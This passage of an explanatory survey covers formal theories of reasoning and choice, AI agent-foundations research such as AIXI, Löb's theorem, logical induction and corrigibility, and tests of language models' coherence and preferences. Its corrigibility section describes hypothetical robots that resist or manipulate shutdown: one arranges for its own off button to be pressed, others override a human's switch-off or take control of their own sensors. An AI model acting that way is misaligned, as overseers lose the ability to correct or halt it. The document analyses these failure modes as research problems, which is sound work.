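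The table of formal theories has one advantage in that it only records what happened and doesn't infer that a theory is true from its success. Applying its rates to a new theory still assumes that people propose good theories about as often as they used to. They may now do so more often, because they can use software to look for contradictions before they publish, or less often, because earlier theorists may already have taken the easier concepts.

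Realists also reply that scientists usually keep the parts of a rejected theory that were responsible for its success. Physicists dropped the ether but kept the equations for light. Critics answer that the physicists of the time couldn't have told which parts those were. Formal theories fit this pattern quite well. Logicians recovered Frege's arithmetic from a weaker principle, and Stalnaker's logic of conditionals remained in use after philosophers rejected the thesis that was supposed to support it. But in both cases, someone had to find the error before anyone knew which part to keep.

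### Do philosophers converge?

The table covers only exact theories, and evidence about philosophy as a whole points to slower progress. Chalmers argues that philosophers have converged much less on the big questions of their field than mathematicians and natural scientists have on theirs. He compares the 23 problems that David Hilbert set for mathematics in 1900 with those in Bertrand Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912). When Chalmers wrote, mathematicians had clearly solved about ten of Hilbert's problems and partly solved seven, while none of Russell's had a solution that everyone accepted.

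Chalmers's explanation is that philosophical arguments for strong conclusions nearly always contain a premise that an opponent can reject without giving up much. Refutations are more widely accepted. When he informally asked philosophers for arguments that nearly everyone accepts, most of the candidates were arguments against specific views. His examples of decisive or widely accepted refutations include those of justified true belief, Stalnaker's thesis, Frege's law and purely formal inductive logic, which correspond to four of the five theories labelled "overturned" in the table. That label is therefore probably the most reliable one in the table.

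Gettier's refutation of the theory that knowledge is justified true belief is less widely accepted than its reputation suggests. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports a 2020 survey completed by 1,785 philosophers. Of those who answered the question about knowledge, 24% accepted or leaned towards justified true belief, though some of them may have had a repaired version in mind.

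Respondents could choose more than one answer to some questions, so these shares need not add up to 100%:

| Question | Answers accepted or leaned towards |
| --- | --- |
| Knowledge | No analysis 31%, justified true belief 24%, another analysis 32% |
| Causation | Making a difference 37%, a physical process 22%, can't be analysed 20% |
| Truth | Correspondence to facts 51%, deflationary 25%, epistemic 10% |
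| Logic | Classical 54%, non-classical 26% |
| Progress in philosophy | A lot 42%, a little 47%, none 4% |

Views also change slowly. Among comparable departments, the largest shift between 2009 and 2020 on any of the thirty repeated questions was 7.5 percentage points, and most shifts among people who answered both surveys were under two points. However, the organisers looked for questions that were widely familiar and worked as multiple choice, so the survey gives little evidence of how far philosophers agree on narrower or conditional claims. For example, philosophers disagree about what truth is, but they can use Tarski's definition whichever of these views they hold.

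Optimists emphasize such agreement. Frances, in *Extensive Philosophical Agreement and Progress*, finds plenty of it on three kinds of claim: reasons for or against a view, elementary truths about basic notions, and heavily qualified claims about what follows from certain assumptions. Others, including a blog post published by Oxford University Press (2018), distinguish lasting topics from the questions philosophers ask about them at a given time. On this view, philosophers can make progress by answering one question about the mind and moving on to another, even though the topic stays the same. *Is There Progress in Philosophy?* objects that the philosopher Daniel Stoljar, a leading optimist, avoids the historical evidence, and that some controversies about the mind have hardly changed since the seventeenth century.

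Both sides seem to be right about different claims. The agreement Frances describes is real, and much of it has the form "if you accept this, you must accept that". Theorems provide the same kind of conclusion, but it is much less help to someone who needs to know which claims to accept to begin with.

### What the survivors had in common

The theories that held up all had narrow purposes. Tarski defined truth without saying which sentences are true. Kolmogorov's axioms don't supply starting probabilities, and Pearl's calculus takes the causal graph as given. Carnap and Solomonoff ran into trouble when they tried to supply the starting probabilities too. This is probably the strongest pattern in the table, but it is partly a result of the scoring, because a theory with a narrower purpose can fail in fewer ways.

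Independent definitions that agree are a good sign too, as with computation. Agreement is stronger evidence when people reach it from different starting points and without trying to match. Stalnaker reached his logic by two routes, but he laid out both himself. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and Savage's also lead to the same formula, expected utility, but philosophers still dispute whether a rational person must follow it.

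Feedback from use helps because wrong answers then cause problems for someone. Programmers relied on Tarski's method to describe what their programs do, and engineers who applied the logic of knowledge to codes soon had to change the logic. Philosophers rarely depend on one another's results in this way. They specialise as scientists do, but *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) argues that they can't combine small answers into large ones because they are too suspicious of taking other experts' findings for granted.

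Only five theories held, and most of them had all three features, so we can't separate the effects of each feature. Use may also be as much a result of success as a cause of it, because engineers don't adopt a theory that is obviously broken.

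## What happened when researchers tried to specify an AI's reasoning or goals formally?

Engineers adopted most of the successful theories after others had worked out the philosophy. Since about 2000, a small group of researchers has tried to formalise good reasoning and safe goals for AI before anyone builds the systems that would need them.

In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, who was then running the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), described the hope behind this work in *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering*. His main example was causation, which philosophers had argued about for centuries before Judea Pearl turned their ideas into mathematics and engineers turned the mathematics into software. Muehlhauser thought the problems of safe AI could follow the same path. But he warned that people seem "much less skilled at turning philosophy into math, without leaving anything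 out" than at turning mathematics into engineering. He cited Solomonoff's theory, which some sophisticated thinkers had mistaken for a complete solution to induction. He was too hopeful about the engineering in his main example, since programs that infer causes from observations have done poorly in tests on real measurements.

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, explained why MIRI still tried to specify an AI's reasoning and goals formally. Their example was a search program, reported in 2002, that was supposed to design an oscillator but instead turned the tracks of a circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. They argued that a more capable system could find solutions that no test had covered, so its designers need to understand why it should behave well.

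Researchers who tried to specify an AI's reasoning or goals formally took chess as their model. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the tree of all possible games. Nobody can run that search, but his description shows what practical chess programs approximate.

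### An ideal agent with a bad prior

In 2000 Marcus Hutter defined AIXI, an ideal agent for any environment that a computer could simulate. At each step, AIXI acts and then receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. It chooses actions as follows:

1. It gives every computable environment a starting probability, with simpler ones more likely, as in Solomonoff's prior.
2. It updates these probabilities after each observation.
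3. It picks the action with the highest expected future reward, averaged over all the environments.

Hutter and Shane Legg also defined an agent's intelligence as its average reward across these environments, weighted the same way. AIXI gets the highest possible score by definition.

The choice of universal machine changes the number of prediction errors by at most a constant. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that AIXI has no similar guarantee, and that some choices of machine can make it do nothing forever.

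1. Define an environment called "hell". While the agent does nothing, hell behaves exactly like AIXI's usual mixture of environments. If the agent ever does anything else, its reward is zero from then on.
2. Choose a universal machine that gives hell about 99% of the probability and the usual mixture about 1%.
3. Suppose doing nothing earns an average reward of 0.1. It earns this in hell too, so it is worth 0.1.
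4. Anything else earns 0 with 99% probability and at most 1 with 1% probability, so it is worth at most about 0.01.
5. AIXI therefore does nothing. As long as it does nothing, hell and the usual mixture predict the same observations, so it never learns that hell isn't real.

The same construction works for any computable way of behaving that keeps earning more than a chosen minimum. The bad machine can run the original machine's programs with a translator of only about 7 bits. In prediction, a difference this small would cause only a few extra errors, because a predictor is shown the right answer after every guess, while an agent observes only the results of the actions it takes.

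An AIXI with a bad prior can score close to the minimum on an intelligence measure that uses another prior, while a policy of doing nothing can score close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), also describes a prior that stops AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI, from taking any action.

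One remedy is to make the agent explore. An agent called BayesExp eventually does well on average in every computable environment, whatever its prior, but it has to take actions that are, by its own estimate, very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. The other remedy is to use only natural universal machines. Leike and Hutter agree that their bad machines are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of "natural". Attempts to rule out predicates like "grue" met the same problem.

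Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Hutter and Legg, still treat AIXI as the best-understood theoretical limit of machine intelligence. They say it relates to practical AI as thermodynamics relates to building an engine, and acknowledge that this theory is not the main driver of modern AI. They also note that AIXI considers only computable environments but is not computable itself, so it can't consider an environment that contains AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) extends the theory to agents that are part of their environment and share it with their equals.

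### Why a proof-based agent can't trust its successor

Real agents are part of the world they reason about. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys the resulting problems. For example, an agent's model of the world has to fit inside the agent, and the agent has to reason about itself as a physical object. It may also be able to rewrite itself or build a successor, in which case it has to decide whether to trust the result.

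Suppose a robot acts only after proving, in a formal system T, that the action is safe. It could build a smarter successor that follows the same rule. It can't predict everything the successor will do; if it could, the successor wouldn't be smarter. So it has to reason that the successor will do only what T proves safe, and that whatever T proves safe is safe.

The second part of this reasoning is the problem. Let S be "opening the valve is safe". The robot needs T to prove "if T proves S, then S". Martin Löb showed in 1955 that T can prove this only if it also proves S:

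1. Suppose T proves "if T proves S, then S".
2. The method that produced the liar sentence also produces a sentence L equivalent to "if T proves L, then S".
3. If T proves L, then T also proves that T proves L, since checking a proof is mechanical. From these two, T proves S.
4. T can carry out the reasoning in step 3 itself. So T proves "if T proves L, then T proves S". Combined with step 1, this gives "if T proves L, then S".
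5. That sentence is equivalent to L, so T proves L. By step 3, T proves S.

So the robot can trust its successor about the valve only if T already proves that opening it is safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in 2013, and it became known as the Löbian obstacle. A robot that uses a stronger system than T can prove that T is sound and trust a successor that uses T, but then each generation has to reason in a weaker system than the last.

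Limiting the length of proofs doesn't remove the obstacle, since a version of Löb's theorem also holds for bounded proofs, as Andrew Critch showed in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016). But the theorem can also help agents cooperate. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both would do better if both cooperated than if both defected. A program called FairBot reads its opponent's code and cooperates if it finds a proof that the opponent will cooperate. When two FairBots meet, their code implies that they cooperate if there is a proof that they do. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists, so they find it and cooperate.

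### Partial answers

One approach replaces proof with probability. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász showed that a language can contain its own probability function P, although it can't contain its own truth predicate. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) presents this as a loophole in Tarski's theorem. P follows the rule that if P(A) lies strictly between two fractions, the agent is certain that it does.

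Let G be the sentence "P(G) is less than 1/2".

- If P(G) were less than 1/2, the agent would be certain of that, and so certain of G. Then P(G) would be 1.
- If P(G) were more than 1/2, the agent would be certain of that, and so certain that G is false. Then P(G) would be 0.
- So P(G) is exactly 1/2. The agent knows this value as accurately as it likes but not exactly, and so can't tell whether G is true.

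Yudkowsky's *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* acknowledges that the proof shows such a P exists but doesn't show how to compute it. The proof also didn't settle when to trust a successor. A year later, Soares and Fallenstein reported that many of the old obstacles carry over to early probabilistic logics.

Others have changed the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) shows that in S5, the standard logic of knowledge, agents who can reason about sentences like L would know everything, including falsehoods. Löb's proof uses distribution, positive introspection (whoever knows something knows that they know it) and the rule that agents know whatever the logic proves, all of which S5 has. S5 also has the truth axiom, so agents know, for every S, that if they know S, then S. By Löb's argument, they would then know every S. Ahrenbach offers two logics that avoid this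 result and keep the truth axiom. The natural principle to give up instead is positive introspection.

Ahrenbach argues that epistemic logicians already allow self-reference, because the definition of common knowledge refers to itself. This overstates the case, since S5 with common knowledge is consistent and engineers use it safely. The collapse requires sentences like L. An agent that reasons about its own code might well form such sentences, but a network protocol doesn't need them.

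In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) return to probability, studying agents that maximise expected utility and follow updateless decision theory. Under this theory, a relative of functional decision theory, an agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before learning about its situation. If outcomes depend only on what the agent does and not on how it thinks, an agent that chooses its whole policy at once never strictly prefers to modify itself, because some policy without self-modification would produce the same behaviour.

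Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because an agent that decides everything at once never has to trust a later self. They also prove a result for agents that decide one step at a time, but only by assuming that these agents always coordinate with their later selves. They describe their proofs as sketches and say that such theorems are far from practical advice.

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) suggests reasoning with estimates that later arguments can overturn. Someone who learns that there is a good argument for a claim could then revise their estimate without seeing the argument. Löb's theorem doesn't seem to rule this out, but it is still only a proposal.

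### Betting on mathematics

Logical induction is probably the programme's best technical result. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI asked what probabilities an agent should give to mathematical claims it hasn't yet had time to prove or refute. The ordinary Dutch book standard requires the agent to be certain of every theorem already, which no computer can achieve.

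Their weaker standard uses an imaginary market. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true, and its price is the agent's probability for that sentence. The agent sets new prices each day, while a theorem prover gradually settles more sentences. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not. The agent is a logical inductor if no trader with a polynomial-time strategy exploits the market. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) states that a computable logical inductor exists for any such theorem prover.

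The agent must eventually stop making any mistake that a simple strategy could profit from:

- It can't keep leaving itself open to a simple Dutch book, for instance by pricing both A and "not A" at 60 cents.
- Suppose it had to price "this digit of pi is a 7" for digits too distant to calculate in time. If the digits show no pattern that a fast program could detect, its prices must approach 10 cents.
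- If a fast program lists theorems one per day, the agent's price for each day's theorem must approach $1, even if the proofs take far longer to find.

Logical inductors also come to trust their own future prices, which is a kind of self-trust that Löb's theorem denies to proof systems.

To construct a logical inductor, *Logical Induction* first shows that for any trader there are prices at which it makes no trades. The algorithm combines many traders into a single "supertrader", adds more each day, and searches for prices that leave the supertrader with nothing to gain. The number of possible price combinations grows exponentially with the number of sentences, so nobody can run the search for long. The guarantees also apply only in the long run. A trader may first make a large profit, as long as it is finite, and nobody can say by what date the prices will be good. The theorem is correct,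 but it provides a definition of good reasoning under limited time, not a practical method.

### The off switch

Even an agent that reasons well needs a goal. Soares and Fallenstein point out that an agent like AIXI, whose reward depends on what it observes, would benefit from seizing control of its own sensors. The alternative is to define the goal in terms of the world. But if the goal is to make diamonds, defined as a certain arrangement of atoms, and the agent then learns that the world is made of quantum fields, somebody has to specify what counts as an atom in the new theory.

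Since designers will make mistakes, they also want a system that lets them correct it. MIRI called this property corrigibility and reduced it to the narrower problem of defining preferences that make an agent shut down when someone presses a button, but give it no reason to cause or prevent the press.

In 2015 Soares, Benya Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong analysed utility indifference, Armstrong's idea of compensating the agent for being shut down. If someone presses the shutdown button, the agent gets a bonus that makes shutdown worth as much to it as it would expect to get if no one pressed it. In an invented example of what can go wrong, a robot can choose between a safe job worth 60 and a gamble equally likely to be worth 100 or 0.

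1. The gamble is worth 50 on average, so the robot should take the safe job.
2. But suppose the robot can arrange for someone to press the button whenever the gamble fails.
3. If nobody presses the button, the gamble must have succeeded, so it is worth 100.
4. The bonus makes shutdown worth 100 as well. The robot therefore prefers the gamble, and has a reason to get its own button pressed.

Designers can block this by calculating the bonus as if an outside intervention had prevented the press. The agent then plans as though nobody will ever press the button, so it won't spend even a penny to keep the button working, and may build helpers that ignore it. The four researchers left the problem open.

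Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried a different approach in 2016 with the off-switch game, in which a robot is uncertain what people want. Suppose the robot thinks an action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to Ann and a 40% chance of being worth −10. If it acts immediately, the expected value is 2. If it waits for Ann to allow the action or switch it off, and she always decides correctly, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6, so it has a reason to let her switch it off. But if she decides wrongly a fraction e of the time, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, so the robot will override her if it thinks she is wrong more than 40% of the time.

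Ryan Carey showed in 2018 that this protection also fails if the robot's model is wrong. Suppose a programming error makes the robot certain that the action is worth 10. It then thinks it has nothing to learn from Ann, and will override her if it sees any chance that she will make a mistake. The off switch can therefore fail when the designers have made a mistake, which is one of the times people most need it.

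Elliott Thornley's proposal relies on incomplete preferences. The robot can prefer one outcome to another if it runs for the same length of time in both, but it has no preference between outcomes if the lengths differ. Suppose it collects 10 coins if someone shuts it down at noon and 15 if it runs until evening, and blocking the shutdown button costs one coin. Blocking leaves it with 9 coins instead of 10 if it stops at noon anyway, and 14 instead of 15 if it runs until evening. Blocking is worse for both running times, so the robot doesn't do it. This works only if resisting shutdown always uses up something the robot values, and if the robot doesn't complete its preferences in the way John Wentworth and David Lorell described. Thornley thinks the first condition is realistic.

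In 2025 Aran Nayebi proposed a framework that replaces a single reward with five separate scores, for deferring to people, keeping the off switch accessible, telling the truth, having little impact and doing the task. The scores are weighted so heavily in that order that no gain on a later one can make up for a loss on an earlier one. Nayebi proved that an agent with these scores defers to people in a version of the off-switch game where neither side sees everything. He also proved that over many steps, the chance of a violation stays below a limit even if the agent has learned the scores slightly wrong. However, he proved that no procedure can always tell whether an agent that an attacker has modified will ever break the rules.

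This is the most complete result so far, and it addresses Carey's objection by allowing for errors. But the proofs take for granted that the scores for truthfulness and impact measure roughly what people mean by those words, and every theorem would still hold if the scores formalised those concepts wrongly.

### A goal written as a formula

Orthogonal, a research group that Tamsin Leake co-founded in 2023, went further and tried to write an AI's entire goal as mathematics. The reasoning was that an AI's concepts may change as it learns, while a formula stays the same. Leake's main proposal, called QACI, does not list human values. Instead, the formula refers to people who could work them out:

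1. Researchers save a file of random data on a computer, and some time later save a second file.
2. The formula picks out both files within a mathematical description of the universe.
3. It asks what the second file would have contained if the first had held a question instead, such as what the AI should aim for.
4. The answer can include a new question for another round, so the researchers can in effect deliberate for as long as they need. Their final answer defines the goal.

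The AI only has to make good guesses about the formula's value, not calculate it, much as a mathematician might guess whether an unproved conjecture is true.

QACI leaves judgements of right and wrong to people, which partly avoids the common objection that people recognise right and wrong in ways no formula can capture. But its second step needs a prior over possible universes, which brings back the choice of universal machine, and its third needs a theory of counterfactuals. The formula would also be hard to test, because if it picked out the wrong file, nobody could find out by evaluating it. Auditors found errors even in Lean statements that they could compare with a source.

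### How people judged the programme

Outside reviewers disagreed about MIRI's work. In 2016, technical advisers to the foundation Open Philanthropy were unimpressed by several of MIRI's papers, and the foundation then gave MIRI a modest grant. A year later it gave much more, partly because a leading machine learning researcher had written a very positive review of the work on logical induction.

In 2024 MIRI made policy and public communication its priority, and its agent foundations team, which had worked on these problems, left to continue independently. Yudkowsky and Soares had come to think such research was unlikely to produce significant results in time. Their judgement was about speed, and it doesn't imply that the problems have no formal solution.

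In 2018 the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that research on formal theories of rational agents relied on "realism about rationality", the idea that intelligence is more like momentum than like evolutionary fitness. A short equation can describe momentum but not an organism's fitness, which depends on nearly everything about the organism and its surroundings. Ngo thought intelligence was probably as messy as fitness, so theories of a perfectly rational agent might reveal little about real ones.

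Defenders replied that biologists still need the concept of fitness, and that logical induction was an attempt to move away from perfect rationality. Others pointed to cryptography, which people practised for centuries with little theory. Cryptographers can now show that many codes are secure if a few well-studied conjectures are true, though they can't prove the conjectures. Critics answered that people can build long chains of reasoning only on concepts that yield precise predictions. By 2025 Ngo largely accepted the view he had criticised.

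He said so in a discussion that *Agent foundations* (Altair, 2025) had started about whether the field needs experiments. Altair, who works on these problems full time, wrote that it was hard even to think of a relevant experiment. Powerful agents don't exist yet and would be too dangerous to build as a test. Altair thinks researchers already have enough information about agents and need to understand it better, as Turing did with computation.

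One critic objected that the comparison with Turing is selective, because people remember the few elegant theories that turned out to be useful and forget the rest. Computation may be unusually easy to formalise. The critic also argued that researchers can study humans and current AI models, and that a theory that doesn't apply to either probably won't apply to the first powerful AI systems. Another participant replied that most experiments don't produce useful results either, and that base rates don't measure how valuable the rare successes of pure theory have been.

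The histories of formal theories give each side some support. Proofs or examples exposed the problems in nearly all the theories that ran into trouble, and Leike and Hutter found AIXI's weakness the same way, so theorists can discover serious errors without experiments. But the theories that held up were also ones that people used, and hardly anyone has used AIXI or logical induction in a way that would reveal a mistake. Altair answered that the aim is to apply the theory eventually, and that after more than three years of work there was not yet a theory to check.

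## Do trained AI systems follow these theories without having them built in?

Developers train today's AI systems on data and rewards, without first choosing a theory of belief or choice. A system could still end up following one, and the theory would then predict its behaviour whether or not its designers endorse it. Guarantees proved for expected utility maximisers, such as the off-switch game's result that an uncertain robot defers to people, may not apply to systems that don't maximise expected utility. Researchers used to rely on coherence theorems alone to argue about whether trained systems would follow such theories, but they can now also test current models.

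### Probabilities that don't add up

In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested whether seven current language models obey the law of total probability. Suppose a model reads a news source's track record and gives a 70% chance that the source is careful. It also gives the source's latest report a 90% chance of being true if the source is careful and 40% if it isn't. Its overall probability for the report should be 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 40% = 75%. Potash asked for each number in a separate conversation and compared the model's stated overall probability with the one calculated from its other answers.

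Potash measured the gap in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where a move from 1% to 2% counts about as much as one from 33% to 50%. In the example, a direct answer of 65% would give a gap of 0.48. Because some gaps come from unstable answers rather than inconsistent ones, Potash asked some of the questions in three wordings and estimated how much of the gap persisted.

| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap | Could the persistent gap be zero? |
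| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | No |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | No |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | Yes |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | No |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | Yes |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | No |

The persistent gap is a root mean square over fewer questions, so a few large gaps can push it above the average, as with DeepSeek. The two best models were off by less than two percentage points on average. All seven models were nearly consistent on simple synthetic problems that stated every number, which require only calculation. The gaps grew when a claim combined several linked parts, and were largest when the records for such a claim used words like "usually" instead of numbers. DeepSeek's persistent errors arose even when the records gave every number. Models that reasoned at greater length were no more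 consistent.

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) tested models' answers against the probability axioms together, by calculating the largest profit a bettor could guarantee from those answers. They asked 15 models about 14 events, such as whether a stock's return the next day would fall within a certain range, and put each question in a separate session. One model gave probabilities of 40% and 38.33% to two neighbouring ranges, but 81.67% to the two combined. Someone who buys a bet on each range and sells one on the combination makes about 1.1 cents per dollar staked, whatever the stock does.

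The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from 2025, to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. The models differed much less in accuracy, though the more coherent ones tended to be more accurate.

In further experiments, GPT-OSS-120B's coherence depended heavily on the request. Adding an irrelevant note, such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way", made it less coherent, and some notes increased the guaranteed profit about tenfold. Asking about all 14 events at once removed nearly all of the incoherence. Across five repetitions, 95% of the model's answers were identical, so randomness wasn't the main cause of the incoherence. The model can therefore produce coherent probabilities when asked about all the events together, but its separate answers don't seem to come from a single stored set of probabilities.

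Models also give contradictory answers on more abstract subjects. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) checked answers to conceptual questions against 567 constraints, such as the rule that "A and B" is never more probable than A. In August 2026, even the best model was well short of full consistency.

Coherence would not show that a model's probabilities are accurate. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain every stock will rise by exactly 150% is coherent. Incoherence is more informative, because if two answers conflict, at least one is wrong. In all seven of Potash's models, larger gaps went with larger errors, so users can use gaps to identify unreliable answers without knowing the correct ones.

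### Utilities that predict choices but not effort

The best-known evidence that language models have something like a utility function is from early 2025, and the models it covers are now old. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They then gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², chosen so that the probability of preferring x to y came as close as possible to

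Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and the variances add up to 1, the model should choose x 84% of the time.

The formula fitted larger models better. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, compared with the 25% that random choices would produce. Larger models also valued lotteries closer to the average utility of their prizes, as expected utility theory requires. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest gave the answer with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Some of the fitted values were disturbing, such as GPT-4o's, which implied that one Japanese life was worth about ten American ones.

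In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether such utilities motivate the models. They fitted utilities to seven newer models, and the utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices not used in the fitting. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and told it that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. Other models judged pairs of entries without knowing what the sponsor had promised.

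| First prompt | Second prompt | Judges preferred the first entry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outcome the model ranks high | Outcome it ranks low | 51.2% |
| Appeal to make an effort | No appeal | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer | "You are a skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance. The other rows show that the models could vary the quality of their work and that the judges could notice the difference. So a utility function can predict a model's choices between outcomes very well without driving its other behaviour. Perhaps the models have preferences but have learned to do assigned work equally well whatever the reward. Even then, their utilities wouldn't predict how hard they would work. The experiment didn't include the strongest models of 2026, which may behave differently.

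Wording also changes models' preferences. Expected utility theory assumes that the way outcomes are described doesn't affect people's choices between them. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) reports that all seven models it tested changed their advice on high-stakes decisions when the same odds were described as losses instead of gains. With conversational prompts, tested on three model families, advice differed between the two wordings in 34% of comparisons. Repeated answers to the same wording differed in only 7%, so most of the change wasn't random. The context of a purchase also affects models' choices. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), models chose the premium version of a product far more often as a special treat than as a normal purchase, and somewhat more often when paying by gift card than from a checking account.

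Mazeika and colleagues handled choices that change with the order of the options by presenting each pair in both orders and pooling the answers. This is reasonable if the aim is to estimate an average preference. But a model that always picks the first option then appears indifferent between all outcomes, even though its choices don't depend on the outcomes. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) therefore sets conditions that a model should meet before its fitted utilities are treated as stable preferences. For example, it should be equally likely to choose either of two labels for the same option.

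Preferences measured by questionnaire don't fully carry over to games either. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares predictions from the questionnaire with what the models did in the last round of each game, when they had no later rounds to plan for. The two still differed, most consistently in how much money the models earned for themselves.

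### One box, but by which theory?

Current models know a great deal about decision theory. Cooper and colleagues' index includes 407 questions that have objectively correct answers. They cover situations like Newcomb's problem, where an agent's choice is evidence about what a predictor or a copy of the agent does. Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of these questions correctly, and Epoch AI puts the score for random guessing at 40%. Another 130 questions ask which option the model favours.

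Models seem to favour one box. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* describes an informal test of seven leading models from early 2026, all of which took one box. Follow-up questions make it hard to credit this to a theory. When the tester cut the million-dollar prize to $1,001, only DeepSeek and Kimi switched to taking both boxes. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, evidential decision theory also recommends switching:

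- One box: 0.99 × $1,001 = about $991
- Both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $2,001 = about $1,010

Functional decision theory gives the same answer here, and causal decision theory recommends both boxes whatever the prize. Grok calculated roughly these numbers and still chose one box. The models that kept choosing one box may have remembered the usual answer to a famous puzzle, or they may have assumed an almost perfect predictor, since one box is the better choice if the predictor is more than 99.95% accurate.

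The tester also posed the problem in which a gene causes both smoking and cancer. Six models chose to smoke, and the seventh declined to give a personal answer. Functional decision theory recommends both taking one box and smoking, though some evidential theorists reach the same combination. A few conversations per model aren't enough to show which theory, if any, explains the answers.

Training can change which theory a model favours. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* describes an experiment in which Kimi K2.6 played a prisoner's dilemma against copies of itself. Two cooperators get 1 point each and two defectors get 0. If only one cooperates, the cooperator loses 1 and the defector gets 2. The experimenters sampled 16 answers at a time, scored each against the others, and reinforced those that did better than average. If half of the answers cooperate, cooperators average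 about 0 points and defectors about 1, so training favours defection.

After this training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name causal decision theory as the correct one. On the 130 questions about its own views, 24 answers moved from evidential to causal and 2 moved the other way. For comparison, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each named functional decision theory in 100 out of 100 answers. The experimenters designed their set-up to produce the effect with few resources and don't know how large it would be in ordinary training. But the result shows that a model can come to endorse a theory because of how its trainers calculate rewards, without any new argument for the theory.

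A model may also play differently from how it says one should. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that signs that players are similar can lead models to cooperate. It sorts the models' written reasoning by justification, such as that the players' choices are independent or that similar players will choose alike.

### What a capable agent must have learned

Tests like these cover only the questions someone thought to ask, but two theorems show what any sufficiently capable agent must have learned, regardless of its training.

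In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) considered an agent that makes a decision after learning how someone has changed its environment. They proved that its decisions reveal what causes what. In an invented example, an agent has to guess whether a lamp is on without seeing it.

1. Tell the agent that someone will force the lamp off with probability m, and otherwise leave it alone. If the lamp is normally on with probability p, it is now on with probability (1 − m) × p.
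2. An ideal agent guesses "on" until this falls below one half. If it changes its guess at m = 37.5%, then 0.625 × p = 0.5, so p is 80%.
3. Repeat the test while someone also forces the wall switch up. If p changes, the switch affects the lamp.

The theorem covers nearly all decision problems of this kind. If an agent chooses optimally after every such change, its choices determine the full causal graph, with probabilities, of everything that affects the result. If it chooses almost optimally, they determine an approximate graph that may lack some weak causal links.

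These conditions are demanding, since the agent has to cope with changes to every relevant variable, including ones it can't observe. The proof also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment, as when the agent only classifies images. Richens and Everitt expect they could remove this assumption.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, studied agents that do act on their environment. They assumed that it has finitely many states, that the agent sees the current state, that it can reach any state from any other, and that the effects of its actions have fixed probabilities. The agent must handle goals with up to n steps, and succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would. Its choices then determine the probability P of each effect of each action, with an error of at most

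√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The proof uses either-or goals. Suppose a lever sometimes opens a gate. We ask the agent to pull it 100 times and achieve one of two results: the gate opens at most k times, or it opens more than k times. The agent's first action shows which result it is aiming for. If it changes its aim when k reaches about 30, the lever works about 30% of the time.

For P = 50% and δ = 10%, the error is at most about 11 percentage points if the agent can handle 51-step goals, and at most about 3 points if it can handle 501-step goals. An agent that only pursues immediate results doesn't need to have learned any of these probabilities. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues recovered a fairly accurate model even from agents that did well on average but failed completely at some goals.

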